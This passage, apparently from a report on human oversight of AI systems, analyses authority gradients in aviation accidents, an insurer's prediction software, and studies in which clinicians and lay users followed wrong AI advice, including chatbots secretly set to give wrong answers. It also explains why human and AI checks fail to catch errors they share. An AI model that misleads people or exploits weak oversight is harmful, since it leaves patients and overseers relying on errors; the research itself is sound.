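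The last row of the table suggests a risk in a design that engineers may find attractive, a pump that sets itself after the nurse approves the instruction. This design removes misread decimal points and keying errors, so it raises the carry-out rate for safe instructions, but it also moves the nurse one step further from the patient. The comparison is loose because Milgram's participants in that version were assisting another person rather than approving a machine's action. A hospital could test the effect directly by comparing nurses' selectivity with self-setting and nurse-set pumps in a simulator, with some unsafe instructions among the safe ones.

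## Authority gradients: people who see the error and do not say so

A person who notices an error may keep quiet, or mention it so gently that nothing changes, unlike the teachers who protested in Milgram's experiments. One common reason is the authority gradient, the difference in perceived rank that makes a junior person hesitate to question a senior one. The gradient depends on how the junior sees the relationship, so it can be steep even where the rules require the junior to speak up. For example, an airline's first officer may hesitate to question the captain's decisions even though checking them is part of the job.

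### The flight engineer's question at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway in fog. The collision killed 583 people. Both aircraft were there only because a bombing had closed the airport on Gran Canaria, according to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

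According to NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, the men in the KLM cockpit were captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, first officer Klaas Meurs and flight engineer Willem Schreuder. The tower told the KLM crew to stand by for take-off just as Pan Am's crew radioed that they were still on the runway. Aviation Safety Network reports that the two transmissions produced a shrill noise of nearly four seconds in the KLM cockpit. The tower then asked Pan Am to report when it was clear of the runway, and Pan Am agreed.

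Schreuder heard this second exchange, according to The Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster*. The other aircraft had promised to report when it was clear, so it was presumably still on the runway. Schreuder asked, "Is he not clear then?" and repeated the question. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes", and the take-off continued. In the museum's account, the first officer gave the same answer at the same moment.

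Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) counts the captain's reply to this question as part of the fundamental cause of the accident. The other parts are that he took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, and did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway.

Schreuder had evidence that the captain apparently lacked, but his question conveyed only doubt. The captain could answer it from his existing, mistaken belief. Saying "Pan Am has just said it will report when clear" would have given the captain new information to consider. Asking a question instead of making a statement is a typical example of what linguists call mitigated speech, which is softened or indirect wording.

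Rank is the usual explanation for Schreuder's choice of words, but a recording can't confirm it. He may have asked a question because he was unsure. The confident answer may also have convinced him. If so, the gradient affected what he believed as well as what he said, and better phrasing would have solved only part of the problem.

### Errors that nobody challenged

One accident can't show how often people see an error and don't say so. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reviewed 37 accidents that happened between 1978 and 1990 in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). It had investigated each in depth and found that the crew's actions caused or contributed to it.

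Of the 302 errors the review identifies, 70 were failures by a crew member to notice or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70, the error left uncorrected was one the NTSB considered a cause of the accident.

Crews challenged some kinds of error much less often than others:

| Type of error | Errors made | Went unchallenged |
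|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| Tactical decisions | 51 | 28 (55%) |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 (20%) |
| Procedures | 73 | 11 (15%) |

This pattern fits an authority gradient. A first officer who points out a forgotten switch is correcting a slip that nobody will defend. But one who tells the captain to abandon a landing is questioning the captain's judgement, and the NTSB suggests that first officers may fear this will be taken as a challenge to the captain's authority.

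The NTSB also gives an explanation that doesn't involve rank. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors, the captain failed to do something, such as break off an unstable approach. Nothing marks the moment when an omission becomes an error, so the first officer may keep waiting for the captain to act. A nurse who expects the AI system to lower the insulin rate soon may keep waiting for the same reason.

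The figures come only from accidents, so they leave out every error that a first officer caught on an ordinary flight. The NTSB also could not tell whether the silent crew members had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing.

A simple formula shows why that distinction matters. Let *d* be the probability that the junior person notices an error, *s* the probability that they then report it clearly, and *h* the probability that the senior person acts on the report. The probability that the crew corrects the error in this way is *d* × *s* × *h*. An accident investigator who finds that nobody spoke up has evidence about *d* × *s*, but not about either factor alone. The junior reports 40% of errors if *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, but also if *d* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5. The best remedy is probably a better display in the first case and making it easier to speak up in the second.

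The NTSB leaves out *h* because it counts an error as caught once someone challenges it. But at Tenerife, the KLM flight engineer, Schreuder, asked twice whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway, and the captain continued the takeoff.

Removing the gradient might not help either, because a crew needs someone who decides as well as someone who is willing to object. In 1990, a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway in Detroit and another airliner hit it during take-off. The NTSB cited "a virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots as part of the cause.

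### What crew resource management changed

The airline industry's main response is crew resource management (CRM), training that teaches crews to brief each other, share what they know, and challenge mistakes. Some airlines introduced it voluntarily. In 1990, the NTSB asked the FAA to make it compulsory for the larger carriers.

CRM made speaking up part of the job. A first officer who questions a captain can point to a procedure, so the question should seem less like personal criticism. In the formula, the training aims to raise *s*, and to raise *h* by teaching captains to listen.

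Accident records provide much weaker evidence of how well CRM training worked. In its 1994 review, the NTSB thought that CRM had "likely" improved the performance of many crews, but gave no measurement. GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined 169 accidents at major airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in about 15 accidents the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. These findings show that CRM sometimes failed or was missing, but not how many accidents the training prevented, because accident files don't include flights on which a captain listened and broke off a bad approach.

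Robert Sumwalt, who led a study of crews' own reports of poor monitoring, still saw a need for improvement in a later presentation, *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking: The Problem that Never Went Away*. He cites an NTSB review that found poor monitoring in 31 of 37 accidents, but the latest of those accidents happened in 1990, so the figure can't show whether crews had improved since then. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite another review, which found that crews had monitored poorly in half of 24 accidents where an aircraft under control flew towards the ground. Neither figure separates failing to notice an error from failing to speak up about it.

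The simulator test suggested earlier for self-setting pumps could separate *d* from *s* if the hospital also recorded what the nurses said and asked them afterwards what they had noticed. Comparing trained and untrained nurses would then show whether the training had changed *d*, *s* or both. However, people may claim to have noticed an error once they know it was there. Pausing the simulation to ask would reduce this problem, but the pause might itself alert them.

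### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

Sometimes a person has to choose between two authorities. On the night of 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a passenger Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on both aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both aircraft had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* explains that the systems issued coordinated advisories for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. At almost the same time, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. BFU records that the Tupolev's TCAS issued an advisory to climb faster eight seconds before the collision.

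The first officer in the Tupolev's cockpit, who was sitting behind the two pilots at the controls, did speak up. In BFU's reconstruction of the last minute, he says, "It says 'climb'". The pilot in the right-hand front seat says, "He is guiding us down", and the first officer then asks, "Descend?" His first remark was a plain statement, unlike Schreuder's question. The information reached the front seats, but the crew followed the controller, so in the formula *d* and *s* were adequate and *h* failed.

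The crew had no clear rule to settle the conflict. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. BFU concluded that the system's design allows no response to an advisory except following it, and FlightGlobal quotes it as adding that this can mean departing from an air traffic controller's instructions. The International Civil Aviation Organization now also puts TCAS first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website.

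The rule makes sense because the two TCAS units had assigned the aircraft opposite directions. A pilot who follows air traffic control instead may go the same way as the other aircraft. In an STPA diagram, these are conflicting commands, which an analyst can handle even in the actuator model by stating which one has priority.

People don't always follow a clear rule. Near Bern in 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the air traffic controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

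A hospital should not copy the TCAS rule by putting the AI system above the doctor. TCAS has priority because it has coordinated the manoeuvre with the other aircraft, but an insulin system has no comparable advantage over a doctor who knows the feed has stopped. If the doctor and the system disagree, the better rule may be for the nurse to use the lower of the two insulin rates for a few minutes while the doctor finds out what the system assumed. Clinicians would have to decide how long that is safe.

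### Rank on loan from an employer

Überlingen shows that a rule can give a machine priority over a person. Without such a rule, an AI system has no obvious rank, and experiments with AI supervisors suggest that people obey them somewhat less than they obey human bosses. But an employer can give the system rank by penalizing staff who depart from its output.

A lawsuit in Minnesota alleges something similar. UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's nH Predict software estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported, citing internal documents, that managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

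For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no room for their own judgement. If it applied to an average, they could have let one patient stay longer, but only if others left sooner.

The lawsuit, which patients and their families filed in 2023, cites STAT's finding that the insurer pressured employees to use the algorithm and deny payment for care beyond the predicted date. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

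According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that the care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only these physicians can deny coverage, and the company says they do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for patients' discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing a stay, though the company says coordinators ultimately set the schedule.

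Even if this account is accurate, coordinators could still have been under pressure. Suppose a coordinator thinks a patient needs another week but the predicted stay ends tomorrow. Approving the week would miss the alleged 1% goal, while referring the case would leave the decision to a physician. A coordinator worried about a performance review could therefore refer a case they would otherwise have approved. This is an inference about how such a goal would work, not evidence that anyone did this.

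Better evidence may come from documents that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce in March 2026. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The documents should show whether staff were penalized for departing from the software. The court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage at all.

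The same order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived along with its software, so the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims in the case but let two contract claims continue. They concern whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group denies wrongdoing in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from 4 September, and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting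 class certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026), from 1 September, postponed one expert deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later.

A prediction of how long a patient will stay is information, but it becomes much like a command if a manager tells staff to match it. An analyst who looks only at the software could easily miss this and label the prediction as feedback. The analyst should therefore include the manager as a controller, with UCAs such as "penalizes a nurse for declining an instruction that does not suit the patient".

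The penalty raises *k*, the personal loss from refusing in the earlier calculation. If it applies to every departure, it discourages nurses from declining unsafe instructions as well as safe ones. A smaller burden can also discourage refusal, such as the written reasons that Avola's caseworkers may have to give when they disagree with the tool.

### Silence in an STPA diagram

STPA cannot treat a failure to report an error as a UCA, because a UCA must be about a control action and a report to someone higher up is feedback. In the insulin example, the nurse knows that the feed has stopped, sets the pump to 4 units per hour as instructed, and tells nobody. The controller model has a UCA for setting the pump but not for staying silent. The analyst finds the silence only later, when asking why the AI system's feedback was missing or why the nurse acted against a correct process model.

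The problem is greater if the AI system sends its instructions straight to the pump and the nurse only watches. A nurse who notices the error and keeps quiet then has no UCA, unless the nurse can also stop the pump. An analyst can deal with this by listing important reports next to the control actions and asking what happens if each one is missing, wrong or late. This departs slightly from the *Handbook*, but it covers a failure that appeared in most of the NTSB's 37 accidents, although some of the silent crew members may have noticed nothing.

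In the actuator model, the upward arrow carries even less information. A valve can signal that it has received a command, moved, or become stuck. Similarly, the confirmation button and pump reading from the actuator analysis can show that the nurse has seen an instruction or carried it out, but not that the rate is wrong because the feed is off. Without a way to report that error, *h* is zero, however observant and outspoken the nurse is.

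The hospital has to design a channel for the nurse to report a suspected error. Tenerife suggests that the nurse should send a fact, because a question is too easy to answer from a mistaken belief. Next to the "feed stopped" button suggested earlier, the screen could offer "reading looks wrong" and "other reason", each with the time. There is a precedent in aviation. Over Überlingen, the Boeing crew radioed the air traffic controller to report a "TCAS descent", a short standard phrase for what they were doing and why, without asking for permission.

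The message should also go to a person or system that can act on it. If the nurse reports that the feed has stopped, the AI system should withdraw its instruction and calculate a new rate. It can't do that if the nurse reports only "other reason", so that report should go to a doctor or pharmacist who can overrule the system. In the meantime, the pump should block any increase. The take-off at Tenerife continued while the flight engineer's question was still in dispute. His hesitant wording would have mattered much less under a rule that any doubt about the runway stops the take-off.

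## Automation bias: people who stop checking

A person can object to an instruction, or report a fault in it, only after noticing that something is wrong. People often don't notice because they don't check. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system without checking it against other information, even when that information is easy to get.

It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the patient's glucose is falling towards 4, no instruction appears, and the nurse leaves the pump alone. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it, as when the nurse sets the instructed rate with a reading of 3.6 on the same screen. (The controller model already lists both among the nurse's UCAs.)

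### The early experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In a simple flight simulation, eighty students kept a marker on a target while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, but the aid was occasionally wrong. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

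Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed studies like this one from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever seems to be going well. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

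Attention drifts away from a good system because checking it rarely turns up a problem. Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check an instruction, and 10 of every 1,000 instructions are unsafe. Even if every check works perfectly, the nurse spends 200 minutes on checks per unsafe instruction found. If engineers improve the system until only 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, that rises to more than 33 hours, and the nurse would have to keep checking through weeks without finding one.

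People who see a machine fail do not always start checking it again. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, it navigated badly. A fire alarm then went off, and all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. They had only minutes of experience with the robot and were in the building for an experiment, so the result is better evidence of how people act in an alarm than of how they act over months of routine work.

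### Clinicians who received wrong advice

The closest recent evidence for the nurse comes from trials in which researchers deliberately put errors into a language model's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

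The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 20. If the scores average all six cases and the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the second group's unadjusted loss on the three cases with errors was about 23 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss might have been larger if all of them had.

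The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may be help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors. Other studies do make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice.

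Radiologists can become much less accurate when they believe an AI system has made a suggestion and the suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

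Experience helped, but the best readers still got more than half of these images wrong, even though the mammogram was in front of them.

Pathologists in a randomized crossover trial did much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases. Only 12 cases met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, about one for every ten wrong predictions. These were the model's own errors, so some may have been easier to spot than errors planted by researchers, who usually try to make them plausible.

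Harm also happens outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken finding of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the patient received unnecessary drugs for it.

### When the AI system supplies the evidence

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians do better when they can see the sources behind an AI system's advice. The system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. For each of 16 questions, 46 physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answer.

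CORA improved the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. With its help, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These figures allow a rough estimate of selectivity, here the rate at which physicians switched when CORA was right minus the rate at which they gave up a correct answer when it was wrong:

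| How the physician judged the citations | Switched to right advice | Gave up a right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 76.9% | 65.2% | 11.7 points |
| None supports it | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26.0 points |

Physicians who saw support in CORA's citations were more willing to take its advice but apparently worse at telling good advice from bad. The numbers are small. The citations also weren't assigned at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

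The physicians were checking CORA's answers against documents that CORA had chosen. They had some reason to trust these citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. Trusting an answer because its source looks supportive works on average, but it fails when the answer is wrong.

### Taking over an answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own and stops reasoning about the question. The term is broader than automation bias. They ran three experiments using questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

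Participants with a chatbot could ask it for help with each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, with a short justification. In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot, and they answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The third paid some of them 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance at a $20 prize, and told them immediately whether they had been right. Selectivity follows from how often people took the chatbot's answer once they had consulted it:

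| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Under time pressure, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference from the untimed group was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that they hardly filtered out wrong answers.

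The 79.8% in the first row overstates the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones most people think of first, so many participants would have given them anyway. If those who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as the people without one, and those who ignored it did just as well, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people consulted it, which is still a lot.

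The finding about confidence may matter more for the nurse. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong, and their confidence did not fall significantly as it made more errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who receive AI advice are also less willing to say that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns them money. A nurse who thinks "I don't know whether the system has been told about the feed" may check. An instruction that gives an exact rate could remove that doubt without showing whether the system has been told.

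### Users who ask to be told what to do

These were all tests that researchers set up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do on their own. The four researchers, two of them from the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models read and rated the conversations so that no researcher had to see private messages.

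In one pattern, called action distortion potential, users handed over decisions or actions that depended on their own values. Claude often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner, and users appeared to send it word for word and come back for the next one. Some asked Claude to think for them. Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

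Roughly 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had already done something they did not endorse. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. One summary of these conversations includes the remark "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Sharma and colleagues point out that the true number is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice. The percentages cannot be turned into a carry-out rate, because they are shares of all conversations, about 40% of which concern software, and nobody knows how many suggestions these users ignored. The ratings are also less certain than they look. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always chose the second would be within one level of every level except the fourth.

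Users rated these conversations higher than average. A hospital that evaluated an insulin system by how much the nurses liked it could therefore miss their loss of independent judgement, or even reward it.

These users had asked for direction, often on questions with no correct answer, and checking it was not their job. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. Their study adds to the trials by showing that some people already treat an AI system's words as instructions to carry out, even when no experimenter or employer is involved.

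### People who trust the system too little

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people watch an algorithm make forecasts, then asked them to bet on either the algorithm or a human. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

Physicians can also underuse good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial to test whether a language model improves physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score among the 50 physicians was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some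 physicians must have passed over good advice or never obtained it, perhaps because they asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on algorithmic advice in government. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about the group concerned, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The researchers call this selective adherence. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious.

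These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer *more* to a machine than to a human expert, while Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Someone who accepted all advice, whether from a machine or a human expert, would show no automation bias in the Dutch experiments and a lot in the flight simulation. The second comparison matters more for the insulin system, because an unsafe rate is just as dangerous if the nurse would also have accepted it from a doctor.

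### What decides which effect appears

Participants in both Dietvorst's and Robinette's studies had seen a machine perform badly, but Dietvorst's chose not to rely on it, while Robinette's followed it. Dietvorst's participants had time to compare two forecasters and could see how each forecast turned out, whereas Robinette's had to move at once. A nurse is somewhere between them, with a few minutes at most and little feedback, because glucose falls for many reasons and a bad rate may never be traced to the instruction.

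*Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists more often agree with wrong advice. In Goh's trial, physicians had to get an answer from the model themselves, while those in the trial with planted errors were given a finished recommendation. This may partly explain why the first group benefited so little from the model and the second did so much worse with it. The insulin system is like the second trial in that it presents a finished rate.

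How plausible the advice looks also matters. In Shaw and Nave's study, the wrong answers matched people's intuitions; in Chanda's, the most damaging ones came with a plausible citation; and in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's, participants favoured advice that matched a stereotype. An absurd instruction may well trigger algorithm aversion, but a dangerous one that looks ordinary probably would not.

So the same nurse could rely on the system both too much and too little in one week. After a visible failure, she might reject safe instructions for days, then slowly stop checking again. The average rate at which she carried out instructions that week could still look satisfactory.

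### What researchers have tried

In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to answer for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. A hospital would therefore want to choose carefully what nurses answer for, because accountability could increase commission errors if managers ask nurses only about the instructions they declined.

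In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers with payment and feedback, and 20.0% without them. Because the two were combined, their separate effects are unknown. Feedback is probably harder to provide at a bedside, since somebody has to know the right answer soon after the nurse has acted.

All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour training course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced this effect without eliminating it.

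According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. But the form of the explanation can matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several forms of explanation on radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped the 101 participants most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning gives specialists specific claims to check against the image.

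*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the planted-error design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both the benchmark accuracy and the traffic lights, either may have produced the gain. People had also inserted the errors, and other models may catch those more easily than mistakes that all language models tend to make.

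Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before making their own. One remedy is to show people the evidence and ask for their judgement before revealing the system's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 people, including one that made them decide before seeing the AI system's suggestion. The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least.

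In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who had to record their own answer first agreed less with the AI system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so their carry-out rate was lower with no clear gain in selectivity. In a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarizes, physicians did better with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether they used it as a first or a second opinion. Every physician in Chanda's study had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, yet they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

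### A check that shares the error

In the obedience experiments, people often knew that something was wrong and carried on, which suggested a flaw in the control algorithm. With automation bias, the flaw is in the process model. The nurse believes that the rate suits the patient and acts sensibly on that belief, so the analyst has to find out where the belief came from. In the insulin example, much of it comes from the AI system or from the chart that the AI system has already read.

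Let *v* be the probability that the nurse checks an instruction, and *m* the share of unsafe instructions that the check could expose. If the nurse recognizes and declines every unsafe instruction that the check exposes, the nurse catches a share *v* × *m* of all unsafe instructions.

Suppose that 8 of 10 unsafe instructions come from feeds that somebody stopped without charting, and 2 come from faulty calculations that a comparison with the chart would reveal. A nurse who compares half of all instructions with the chart catches one of the 10 on average, and comparing every instruction raises that to two. Checking the chart can't catch the other eight, because it contains the same error as the instruction. If the nurse instead looks at the feeding pump for half of the instructions, she catches four on average.

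Most of the remedies that researchers have tested, from accountability to payment, mainly raise *v*. That is worth doing only where *m* is reasonably high. An analyst can estimate *m* by writing down, for each belief the nurse needs, which errors its source has in common with the instruction:

| What the nurse needs to know | Source with the same error | More independent source |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's glucose | The reading that the AI system used, displayed next to the instruction | A new measurement with a different meter |
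| Whether the feed is running | The chart, or the AI system's summary of it | The feeding pump itself |
| Whether the rate is reasonable | The AI system's explanation or confidence score | A pharmacist who examines the case before seeing the rate |

The earlier proposal to display the AI system's assumption about feeding still makes sense, but for a narrower reason. "Assumes the feed is running" shows the nurse what to check, but it isn't evidence that the feed is running, so the nurse still has to look at the feeding pump. If the screen showed only "feed: running", a hurried nurse could mistake it for a measurement.

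Engineers could also connect the feeding pump to the AI system. That would prevent most of the eight bad instructions, which is better than relying on a nurse to catch them. However, the instruction and the screen would then both depend on the pump's signal. If that signal stuck at "running", both would again be wrong, and the nurse would need to look at the tube.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". They add that long use of automation wears down the skills this requires. A nurse who has not calculated an insulin rate in two years may see that the feed has stopped but not know how far to lower the rate.

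Adding more AI systems as checkers does not by itself restore independence. In the uncharted feed example, a traffic light based on three other language models would probably show green, because all three would have read the same chart.

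## Who is held responsible when a person carries out an unsafe instruction

Suppose the nurse does check the chart, which wrongly shows the feed as running, and sets the pump to 4 as instructed. The patient has a seizure. The family, the hospital and perhaps a court will ask who was responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

| Meaning | Question | What the answer depends on |
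|---|---|---|
| Assigned duty | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The roles that the hospital and the engineers set up |
| Moral blame | Who deserves criticism? | What each person knew, intended and could have done |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court punish or order to pay? | The law that applies, and what someone can prove |

STPA deals only with assigned duties. Suppose three nurses each set 4 units per hour for a patient whose feed has stopped. Anna relied on the chart. Ben knew about the feed but wanted to avoid an argument. Carla suspected something was wrong and chose not to look. An analyst who models the nurses as controllers records the same unsafe control action for all three, and one who models them as actuators records none. Most people would blame Ben and Carla much more than Anna.

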